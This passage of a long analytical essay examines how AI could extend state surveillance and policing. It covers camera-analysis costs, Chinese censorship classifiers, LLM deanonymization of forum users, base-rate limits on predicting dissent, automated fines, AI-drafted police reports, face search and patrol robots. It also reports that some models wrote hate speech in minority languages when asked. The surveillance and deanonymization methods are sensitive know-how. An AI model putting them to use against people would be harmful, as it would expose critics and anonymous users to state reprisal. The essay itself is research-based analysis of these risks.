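| Only the tenth of frames with the most movement | $3.2 billion |
| Only one million cameras | $315 million |

What the system could detect depends mostly on the number of frames it analyses. Someone walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, and could cross a doorway camera's view between two frames. A theft or an assault might appear in only one ambiguous frame, or in none. A government could reduce the cost by using simple motion detection to select frames, and by starting with the cameras in city centres and near public buildings. Patel also expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold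 every year, which would bring his own figure down to about $300 million within two years.

Patel's cost estimate covers only the model's reading of the images. The government would first need access to those images. Patel argues that US law already lets it obtain bank, phone and email records in bulk without a warrant, but many cameras belong to shops and households, and officials would have to persuade, pay or force the owners to connect them. Transmitting the video would cost extra, and so would generating the model's written descriptions, since Patel counts only input tokens. If each frame took up 100 kilobytes and storage cost two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year's frames would add about $7.6 billion a year.

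The model's descriptions, such as "a man in a red coat enters a bank", also do not identify anyone. Face recognition could run alongside the model, but many surveillance cameras are mounted high up or cover a wide area, so their pictures would be worse than those from cameras that police have placed for face recognition. If the government wanted to name everyone, the problem of very long watchlists would also return.

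The largest omission may be the work of following up on alerts. At Patel's rate, the cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in a million as suspicious, it would raise 864,000 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 18,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If it wrongly flagged one frame in 100,000, checking would take 180,000 people and, at $50 an hour, cost about $26 billion a year, nearly as much as the model. Software could merge repeated alerts about the same scene, and a second model could discard the obvious mistakes. Even so, the number of officials needed depends much more on the system's false alert rate than on the price of tokens.

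## Monitoring speech and searching for unknown opponents

Cameras with a watchlist can find only people the police already know about. To find anyone else, a government has to examine what people write and do. It can sort posts and messages into allowed and forbidden ones, build a profile of one person from scattered records, or try to predict who will become a threat. AI is much better at sorting and profiling than at predicting.

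Most of the evidence here comes from China, where the authorities rarely publish how well their systems perform. Patents, tenders and sales brochures are easier to find than records of use, and they show only what an agency wants or what a company sells.

### Sorting posts and messages

Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own users, so many of the country's censors are company employees. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that AI now does much of this work. It scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Companies can also leave a post up but push it down the search results or show it to fewer people. Borderline cases go to human reviewers.

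Job advertisements are the best evidence of what the software still can't do. In a sample of about 100 that companies posted in 2025, Ryan and colleagues found employers asking for "political acumen" and a feel for the news. The employers wanted people who could recognise satire and coded references and notice when the party line had changed. Most of these jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree, and the most common salary was $420 to $840 a month. More than 3,000 recruitment firms were supplying such staff that year, according to the Open Technology Fund, which Ryan and colleagues cite.

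AI replaces most of the censors and passes the hard cases to the rest. The advertisements don't show how many reviewers the companies would need without AI, or how often the AI is wrong. The advertised jobs include reporting the system's mistakes and any new slang to its engineers, which should reduce the need for reviewers. Ryan and colleagues expect that need to shrink, and models have improved a great deal since 2025.

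Even at these wages, people cost far more than software. At the price Patel assumed for reading camera images, $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read a million posts of 100 tokens each for $10, not counting the tokens in its instructions and answers. A reviewer who earned $420 a month and read 1,000 posts each working day would cost about $19,000 for the same posts.

Censorship also suits AI because false positives do the company little harm. A user whose harmless post is deleted has no formal way to appeal, but the company may have to answer to the regulator for a forbidden post it misses. The company can therefore set a low threshold for deletion, delete too much and still regard the system as a success.

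Companies that sell censorship software make larger claims. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, says its system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and can check group chats at work. Baidu, a search company, reports that it has helped the police in more than 100 criminal cases, mostly through tools aimed at fraud and cybercrime. A smaller firm, Eefung, says one of its products makes writing reports on public opinion over ten times more efficient. These companies are describing their own products, and their claims are not evidence that the tools are accurate.

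The police are also developing their own classifiers. In May 2026, researchers at the Criminal Investigation Police University of China published a model that translates and assesses Chinese-language material from the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*). The model is a research result, and police forces may or may not use it routinely.

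### Languages that the models read badly

AI is much worse at sorting text in languages that few people write. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, so companies have little commercial reason to build good models for their languages. Ryan and colleagues judge that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are too weak in minority languages to monitor what people write in them effectively. They also found companies advertising for reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan.

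The state is paying to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, which develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory says it aims to build a platform to monitor online opinion, give early warning and support decisions. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a telephone company, invited bids to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei chips. Ryan and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as still under development and, in some cases, in testing.

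The gap has become more important since China's Ethnic Unity Law came into force in the summer of 2026. The law includes a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity, and it directs local governments to get better at detecting risks early. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that AI can't yet fully meet these demands. Models that Lopez tested wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when he asked for it. This is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because a model that writes a forbidden sentence might still recognise one, but it suggests that safeguards that work in Chinese don't automatically carry over to other languages.

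Lopez and Ottinger also find that the state has made progress in teaching AI these languages, but that it hasn't reached commercial models. The weakness therefore looks temporary. It comes from a shortage of data and investment, which a government can supply.

### Profiling a person and naming an anonymous one

To build a profile, an officer used to have to read hundreds of reports and remember what was in them. Much of the difficulty was that different offices held the records. netaskari's *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters* describes a Chinese campaign from 2017 to make fragmented provincial police bureaus merge their databases so that ordinary officers could search them.

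That fragmentation has lasted. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. It describes the Communist Party's growing reliance on AI as a workaround for this. The new platforms are supposed to give the leadership a better view of what is happening, while the offices underneath stay as divided as before. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this could create new vulnerabilities.

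The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which also funded the Australian report, summarises a *New York Times* investigation of an exposed police database, a dashboard apparently built for officials in the city of Zhangjiakou. Its nearly 12,000 entries combined passport details, addresses, relationships and financial data with footage from face recognition cameras. They included foreign journalists, some of whom had never been to the city. It is unclear how the police used this information. The database shows that such profiles exist, but not that AI interpreted them.

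*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent who each person was. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. It gave no answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

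In a second test, the system had to find the forum accounts of 987 known people among about 89,000 accounts. It found 45 percent of them at 99 percent precision. An older technique that did not use language models found 0.1 percent. People who had written more were easier to identify. When the only clues were comments about films, the system linked 3 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

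Lermen and colleagues warn that their test accounts were easier to identify than most, because the owners had published their real names and were not trying to hide. They expect a smaller share of people to be identified in practice, but a similar rate of wrong guesses. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, from which Anthropic, the AI company, had removed some identifying details. Among 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seemed to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers could not confirm every match.

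A government that can order a platform to hand over a user's registration details doesn't need this technique for domestic accounts. It matters more for foreign platforms and for critics in exile. An official can also investigate a name the technique produces before anyone acts on it.

### Predicting who will become a threat

China's leaders have long wanted to predict threats to social order. In 2017 the country's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed the Communist Party's top leaders on using AI to do this, according to Schwarck's *Behind the Golden Shield* (2017). Much of what has followed is still only proposed. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for software that would warn police as soon as an incident began to develop. It also lists a year's worth of similar proposals to combine street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts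 and reports from social services.

Officials present prediction as a success. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and calls AI, including predictive crime prevention, a main driver of growing safety. The figure does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. It also concerns ordinary crime, which is much easier to predict than plots against the government because it is far more common.

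Police in Xinjiang have used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in the mass surveillance and arrest of Uyghurs. Ryan and colleagues write that early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that the police had orders to follow the software without question.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid when the trait in question is rare. Suppose that a million people include ten real threats, and that a system correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else:

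true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

precision = 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

Only about one alert in 1,000 is correct. As a rule of thumb, the false alert rate must be as low as the base rate, here one in 100,000, for half the alerts to be correct.

### The calibration dilemma

The example with ten threats in a million comes from Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), who use it in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* to argue that AI cannot deliver a perfect police state. Any predictive system needs a threshold for calling somebody risky. The regime punishes many innocent people and makes enemies of them if the threshold is low, but misses real opponents if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that better AI can never remove it because opponents are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials distort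 the data.

They accept that AI strengthens authoritarian rule in other ways. It can recognise known people in controlled settings, filter predictable content and sort leads for human investigators. Their claim is about searching among millions of ordinary citizens for people nobody has yet had reason to suspect.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. But their result depends heavily on the false alert rate, and the 1 percent in their example is high. The table changes only that rate.

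| False alert rate | False alerts per million people | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.00065%, as in Western Australia's face recognition trial | 6 or 7 | 60% |

At the false alert rate that London's police reported for their camera vans, a search for ten people in a million would produce only about three false alerts. The rarity of opponents is therefore not a permanent barrier by itself, although the police system matches faces and cannot detect disloyalty.

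Moving the threshold can make the dilemma mild, but only if the system distinguishes threats from other people well. Suppose the system gives everyone a risk score, and the scores of threats and of other people follow two bell curves of equal width. If one threshold gives 99 percent accuracy for both groups, a stricter threshold that allows only 6 or 7 false alerts would still catch about six of the ten threats. If the accuracy were 80 percent for both groups, a threshold that allowed equally few false alerts would catch practically none of them. These figures are only illustrative, because real scores seldom follow bell curves so far from the average.

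A regime could also screen people more than once. If a second check of the 10,000 people flagged were 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 100 false alerts would remain. A third such check would leave about one. But checks that use the same messages and phone records would make many of the same mistakes.

Failing that, officers could check the alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that alerts pile up waiting for human review, which is surely right for a small police force. But the Stasi had about 5,600 full-time staff for every million inhabitants, so 10,000 false alerts per million would have meant roughly two for each of them. AI would have helped the Stasi decide where to look, but it would not have replaced many of its officers.

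### Whether dissent leaves a readable signal

Face recognition is so accurate because a face changes slowly, the police have a photograph of it, and an officer can check the match on the spot. None of this is true of a person's future loyalty. In 2022, depositors at rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their frozen accounts. A year earlier, their messages and movements could hardly have identified them as future protesters, because they had nothing to protest about yet. Other people may already oppose the government but pretend to support it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification.

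The police would also struggle to find out how accurate their system was. If they detain somebody who has not yet done anything, nobody learns whether the alert was correct, so developers can't measure the false alert rate, let alone reduce it to a few in a million.

Text may carry a more precise signal than sceptics assume. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one anonymous account in 10,000 had a match to find, a language model could find 9 percent of the matches at a precision of 90 percent. In a million accounts, that would mean nine correct matches and one false one. The estimate is fragile, though, because the test included only 5,000 accounts without a match. If one in 5,000 such accounts were falsely matched, a test of that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing no false matches, but a search of a million accounts would produce about 200. The system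 also had to identify only who wrote existing text, which is easier than predicting who may rebel next year.

Organised opposition is easier to detect than private discontent, because people who plan a protest have to contact one another, meet and perhaps raise money, all of which leaves traces. Finding these people mostly involves sorting messages and building profiles, which AI does well.

**Adaptation.** Organisers know this and try to leave fewer traces. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When the authorities start to watch for certain words or routes, people invent new slang, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and a model trained on last month's behaviour then predicts poorly. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a text filter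 to detect.

This makes relative capability matter, but evasion also limits the people who practise it. A private chat reaches fewer people than a public post, and a group whose members leave their phones at home finds it harder to coordinate. Chinese reviewers' jobs include reporting new slang, so censors learn it too. Surveillance can therefore help a regime even if it never catches the organisers, as long as hiding from it keeps their movement small.

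Local officials send their superiors numbers that make them look good. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that officials may suppress alerts when the leadership wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance, and that companies selling the monitoring software exaggerate its reliability. A leader may then trust bad information more because a computer produced it.

AI could reduce this problem as well as worsen it. Camera footage and payment records are harder for a local official to embellish than a written report, and the platforms that Rinaldi and Mei describe exist partly to give the leadership information that its own bureaucracy has not filtered. But a prediction system needs examples of real threats to learn from, which come largely from police files. If the police arrested the wrong people in the past, a model trained on those arrests will recommend arresting the same kinds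 of people.

### Fear, backlash and China's health codes

However, a ruthless government may not mind false positives. The authorities in Xinjiang evidently accepted some when they told police to obey software that made mistakes. Rulers may even benefit from errors, because people who believe that a system sees everything will censor themselves. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies have acquired AI surveillance. If that is right, a system that predicts badly can still be useful to a regime.

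Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that fear works, but they call it a bluff and expect it to fail eventually. People who see the system make arbitrary mistakes stop believing in it, and their fear can turn into anger. Because everyone pretends to be loyal, the rulers misjudge how angry people are.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is the health code China used during the covid pandemic. An app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. In November 2022, demonstrations against covid controls broke out in several cities, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the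 controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

The case shows that people can turn against an automated control, but it is weak evidence about searching for unknown opponents. The codes were meant to measure the risk of infection, not loyalty. The Henan officials made no statistical error, since they knew exactly whom they wanted to stop. The protesters also had many grievances besides the codes, above all the lockdowns, which confined whole neighbourhoods.

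Covid controls affected almost everyone, so they gave strangers a reason to protest together. A system that wrongly flags one person in 100, or whose mistakes mainly affect an unpopular minority, would give far fewer people such a reason. The protests helped to end the controls, but the authorities then detained or put pressure on some of the protesters, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

Iran's government fell back on force when surveillance failed to deter people. Many women defied the dress code despite street cameras used to detect violations, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to its use of live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

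## Police desk work, fines and investigations

Police officers and civilian staff spend much of their time fining drivers, answering calls, writing reports and identifying people in videos. None of this takes physical force, and most police work doesn't involve hidden opponents. Governments automated traffic fines decades ago with technology far simpler than today's AI.

### Why a camera can fine a driver

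A red-light camera takes a picture when a sensor detects a car crossing the line after the signal has turned red. Some speed cameras use radar. Others work in pairs, reading each number plate twice and dividing the distance between the cameras by the time the car took. A car that covers 2 kilometres in 60 seconds has averaged 120 km/h, even if its driver braked at both cameras. Software compares the speed with the limit, finds the owner in the vehicle register and prepares a letter demanding a fixed fine. Staff test the equipment, look at doubtful pictures, answer objections and pursue people who don't pay.

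Four features of traffic law make this possible. A speed limit leaves almost nothing to interpret, and an instrument can measure whether a driver has broken it. The number plate identifies the registered owner, and the state can usually collect the fine because it knows the owner's address and can take away her car. Much of what speed cameras depend on existed before they did, because governments already required every car to carry a unique plate that is easy to read.

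A traffic camera often can't tell who was driving. Lawmakers in some places have therefore made the car's owner pay the fine no matter who was driving, and in others they require the owner to name the driver. A change in the law can thus make an offence easier to enforce automatically without any progress in AI.

| Offence | Clear rule? | Measurable breach? | Known person to charge? | Collectable fine? |
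|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the plate | Usually |
| Driving without insurance | Yes | Yes, by checking the plate against insurers' records | Yes, from the plate | Usually |
| Holding a phone at the wheel | Mostly | Only by interpreting a picture | Yes, from the plate | Usually |
| Littering | Mostly | Only by interpreting video | Only if something identifies the person | Often |
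| Shoplifting | No, because intent matters | Partly | Only if something identifies the person | Less often |
| Threatening a neighbour | No, because context matters | Rarely | Usually, from the victim | A fine may not be enough |

AI that interprets images helps most with the third column, since it can recognise a phone in a driver's hand. Pedestrians are harder to charge because they have no number plates. Face recognition could identify some of them, but it would need to search a list of the whole population, and searching very long lists produces many false matches.

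### Fines for everything else

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney expect governments to extend this kind of enforcement to any rule they like, including those against littering and jaywalking. The system would notify people of the offence and fine them at once, instead of sending a letter weeks later. Schneier and Penney describe a Chinese man, Lao Duan, whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. Cameras at a Beijing junction recognised his face, and a large screen displayed his name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy. Public shaming like this works even on people who can't afford a fine.

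Instant fines could not be checked before they were issued, so they would have to be checked on appeal. Suppose a system observes each of a city's million residents 20 times a day and wrongly fines someone once in every 100,000 observations. It would issue 200 wrong fines a day. If everyone wrongly fined appealed and each appeal took half an hour, 13 officials working eight-hour days could hear them all. At one error in every 1,000 observations, the city would need 1,250 officials.

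Lawmakers also set existing penalties on the assumption that the police miss most offences. If the police catch one litterer in 1,000 and fine her $200, dropping a wrapper costs 20 cents on average. If a system caught every litterer, a 20-cent fine might deter littering about as well, while keeping the fine at $200 would ruin people for careless habits.

Schneier and Penney worry most about such a system working well. They argue that most people once considered same-sex relationships and marijuana use immoral, and both were illegal. Both then became acceptable while still illegal, and were finally legalized. This required people to break the law and show others that morality could change. If fear of surveillance stops people from experimenting, the majority never sees the alternative, so the law never changes.

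The argument is plausible for private conduct, but weaker for speeding or littering, where few people are trying out a new way of life. Strict enforcement can also speed up reform, because influential people who used to escape punishment may demand a change in the law once it affects them. But a government could avoid that pressure by exempting its supporters, and software makes such exemptions easy to apply.

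### Answering calls

Call handling is harder to automate than traffic fines because callers can raise any subject and often describe it badly. Police in Wuxi, in eastern China, use robots that answer questions about household registration, immigration and traffic, according to *AI-empowered safety*. Other robots at junctions warn riders who aren't wearing helmets. The magazine, which is state media, calls the robots' answers accurate but gives no error rate.

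Software could be good enough to answer calls about registration long before it is safe to let it handle emergency calls unsupervised. The answers to registration questions are in a rulebook, and a mistake may send somebody on a wasted journey. An emergency call handler has to work out from a frightened person's account what is happening, where, and how urgent it is, and treating a real emergency as routine can lead to a death. A police force could still save labour by letting software take routine enquiries and pass every call with any hint of danger to a person.

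### Drafting reports

Police chiefs hope AI can save officers a lot of time on paperwork. An independent review of British policing found that forces could save 38 million officer hours, and College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* lists AI assistants among tools with high potential. In the United States, the best-known product is Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer must review.

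Axon advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it had cut the time they spent writing reports by 82 percent. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, expected the tool to save time but distrusted this figure because it came from officers' own estimates.

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Only some of the officers received Draft One, and the researchers used time stamps to measure how long each report took from start to filing. The tool saved no time. According to Techdirt, a technology news site, this was because officers had to delete irrelevant details, correct mistakes and add important facts that the draft had missed. Yet 48 percent of those who had used the tool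 said it had saved them time, so agencies should be wary of relying on testimonials.

Results elsewhere have been similar. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing its drafts took up much of the time it saved on writing, according to the digital rights group EFF. Adams's summary of the research, quoted by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, includes a 2025 study in which another tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

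The quality of the reports did not make up for this. In a later experiment, 92 experienced police supervisors assessed 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They rated the AI-assisted reports about the same overall as the others but significantly lower on accuracy. They approved both kinds equally often, so their review did little to keep out the less accurate reports.

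The time saved is:

time saved = time to write − (time to review + time to correct)

The mistakes and irrelevant details came from the model, and models have improved greatly since 2024. The missing facts are a harder problem. An audio recording may not reveal that a man had a cut on his hand or that a door had been forced, and a better model can't recover what the recording doesn't contain. Video would capture some of these facts, but not what the officer was thinking.

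Reviewing the drafts could also still take time even if they became excellent. A police report is one officer's account of what he did and saw, and he may have to defend it in court, so he needs to read it carefully. A force could save that time by letting him sign without reading, but the report would then be much weaker evidence. Reports that nobody expects to use in court, such as a record of a lost wallet, would be easier to automate.

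### Predicting where crimes will happen

Some police forces have also used software to decide where to patrol. Geolitica, a company known as PredPol until 2021, used past crime reports to predict each day where and when particular crimes were most likely. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, made between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. According to Futurism, the success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

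A patrol may deter the crime that the software predicted, which would make the prediction look wrong. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore left out every place that officers had visited. This was sensible, but it may have made the software look worse than it was if officers tended to visit the places where crime was most likely. The count also misses unreported crimes.

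Predictions can have a low success rate and still be better than chance, because crime in any one place on any one day is rare. In a town with 700 blocks and 140 burglaries a year, a block chosen at random would have a burglary on a given day about 0.055 percent of the time. Software that was right 0.1 percent of the time would be nearly twice as good as guessing, but it would still send officers to 999 places without a burglary for every one with a burglary. A list of the streets with the most burglaries last year might do as well, so a police force should compare the software with such a list before paying for it.

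Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. Police in China continue to promote prediction. *AI-empowered safety* describes some of their tools, including models that warn of fraud based on patterns such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts. This should be easier than predicting burglaries, because the fraud is already under way and leaves records. Better models may not help much with burglaries, since crime reports from past months contain little information about what a particular burglar will do tonight.

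### Searching for a face after a crime

AI is much more useful for searching evidence that already exists. When police have a picture of a suspect from a security camera or phone, they can compare it with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British parliament's science office. The search returns a list of the most similar faces, unlike live face recognition. An operator checks them and passes any match to investigators.

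South Wales Police found that identifying a suspect took about 14 days without face search and typically minutes with it, according to the Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023). The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that face matching in Scotland has also helped investigations of online child sexual abuse and protected the wellbeing of the officers who work on them.

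Most searches may still produce nothing useful. The Scottish review found that almost 98 percent produced no match or lead. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, reports that British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. The figures probably differ so much partly because they count different things. Software can return a possible match from a very large database even when the culprit isn't in it, because somebody else looks similar.

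Suppose police run 1,000 searches. The culprit is in the database in 500 of them, and the software puts him at the top of the list in 450. In the other 550, the top candidate is an innocent person who resembles him. If officers arrested the top candidate every time, 55 percent of those arrested would be innocent. If an operator first rejected nine in ten of the wrong candidates and none of the right ones, officers would arrest 450 culprits and 55 innocent people, so about 11 percent of those arrested would be innocent.

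Looking at the photographs again won't reliably clear those 55, because the software selected them for their resemblance to the culprit. A witness who sees the same photograph could also mistake the person for the culprit. Investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records or proof that the person was at work.

Police in the US city of Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating candidates from face searches as probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, instead of investigating them independently (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*).

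British inspectors found the same weakness in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises *The Guardian*'s account of their report. Some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence. Others made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they acted inappropriately. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, had itself encouraged the growth in searches. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to run a search before closing any investigation with a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

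The software was also at fault, as the inspectors found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. According to research that CaraComp cites, the top-performing system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are two very specific groups, so typical differences are smaller, and the ratio doesn't show how common the errors were. Some police added to the errors by uploading blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

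The Home Office already knew about the bias. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID*, it said it was confident that training and manual checks protected the public, and it asked for the inspection. The inspectors then found that some investigators weren't making those checks. A better algorithm would put fewer innocent people on the list, but it could also make officers trust the list more. Requiring officers to record independent evidence before requesting an arrest would be an easy safeguard that needs no advance in AI.

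Supervision is weaker for these searches than for live cameras. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the British data protection regulator audited five forces and found that they complied with the law less often when searching stored images than when using live cameras. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked whether the watchdog would have enough money, expertise and power to audit forces. It would also need better records, because the regulator found that police don't always log their searches.

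## Arrest, guarding and crowd control

Police can use a face search to identify a suspect, but somebody still has to make the arrest. Arrest involves several physical tasks, and machines do some of them far better than others.

| Task | What machines can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Watch fixed places or set routes and issue warnings | Deal with anyone who ignores the warning |
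| Pursuit | Follow a person or car from the air | Catch the person |
| Restraint | Very little | Hold and handcuff somebody who resists |
| Search | Detect metal and show what is inside a bag | Pat people down and search homes |
| Transport | Drive a vehicle along a route | Get the prisoner in and out, and guard him on the way |
| Detention | Lock doors, watch cells and detect movement | Feed, treat and move prisoners, and stop fights |
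| Dispersing a crowd | Broadcast orders and drop tear gas | Surround people, push them back and arrest them |

Officers steer many of these machines by remote control. This keeps the officers out of danger but saves little labour, because every machine occupies a person. Autonomous machines can save more. If a machine needs help for a fraction u of the time, then:

machines per operator = 1 / u (at most)

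One operator could look after up to 20 robots if each needed help for three minutes an hour (u = 0.05) and no two needed it at the same time. In a riot they would all need help at once, and the police would run out of operators.

### Robots on patrol

Police in Hangzhou, China, have used 15 traffic robots since May 2026. Each has wheels, stands 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms. It detects riders without helmets and vehicles over the stop line, plays a polite warning, and moves its arms in time with the traffic lights. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that the robots move between set positions without remote control, while police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. Their maker, SUPCON, said in August that nearly 50 were working in about eight cities and that it expected close to 200 by the end of the year.

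China's traffic police robots can't stop anyone. If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to the traffic police, according to *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, 2026). An officer then decides what to do. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) explains that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment.

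Popa also reports that the robots run for eight or nine hours a day. A robot that did this every day would cover about 60 hours a week, as much as one and a half officers on 40-hour weeks. Even 200 robots would free at most about 300 officers from standing at junctions, in a country with roughly two million police.

SUPCON says its Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify this, and the city's police did not comment. The company also says the robots are over 95 percent accurate. If that means 95 percent of warnings are correct, about 8,500 went to people who had done nothing wrong. A mistaken reminder to wear a helmet does little harm, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a machine that arrested people.

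The robots may also have been used less than the publicity suggests. In late June, the state media outlet People's Daily reported that they had worked 647.7 hours in total, or about 43 hours each. That is five days of use at eight or nine hours a day. Either the figure covers only the Labour Day holiday at the beginning of May, or the robots were idle for most of May and June.

Other deployments are closer to demonstrations. In July, two humanoid robots directed traffic outside an AI conference in Shanghai (Xinhua, *Humanoid robots guide traffic on Shanghai streets*, 2026). On 1 November, humanoids joined patrols at the Hangzhou Marathon. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes a robot that, according to its manufacturer, can follow preset routes and withstand heavy rain and temperatures from −20 to 55°C. These abilities would be useful for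 a guard, but one day at a well-staffed event does not show whether the police could manage with fewer officers.

### Drones, armed robots and humanoids

Drones are more useful in a pursuit, where speed matters more than strength. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018, and the drones often arrive before a patrol car. A typical police drone flies for 30 to 40 minutes on one battery. It can show officers where a suspect is hiding, but they still have to go in and arrest him.

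Ukraine has gone furthest in using armed robots on the ground. In December 2024 its Khartiia brigade reported an attack near the village of Lyptsi that used only ground robots and drones. Soldiers operated these machines from a distance, so the attack still needed people, but not on the battlefield. In July 2025 another Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots, and that drones had then guided them to Ukrainian lines. The machines did not have to physically restrain the soldiers, who chose to walk into captivity rather than be killed.

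Autonomy is attractive in war mainly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a machine and its operator. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinions, makes this point in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He adds that a large general model running in a data centre is a very poor choice for steering a weapon, because a drone that loses its link needs a model on board. A government could therefore build autonomous weapons without access to a frontier model.

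Humanoid robots are already cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Unitree, a Chinese company, launched its G1 in 2024 at $16,000, less than many countries pay an officer in a year. But the G1 weighs only about 35 kilograms, so an adult could push it over, and it runs for only about two hours at a time.

### Why it is easier to kill than to restrain

In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive attached to a remote-controlled bomb disposal robot. The robot only had to get close to him. To arrest him, it would have had to take away his rifle, hold him while he fought back, search him and lead him out of the building, which no police robot at the time could do.

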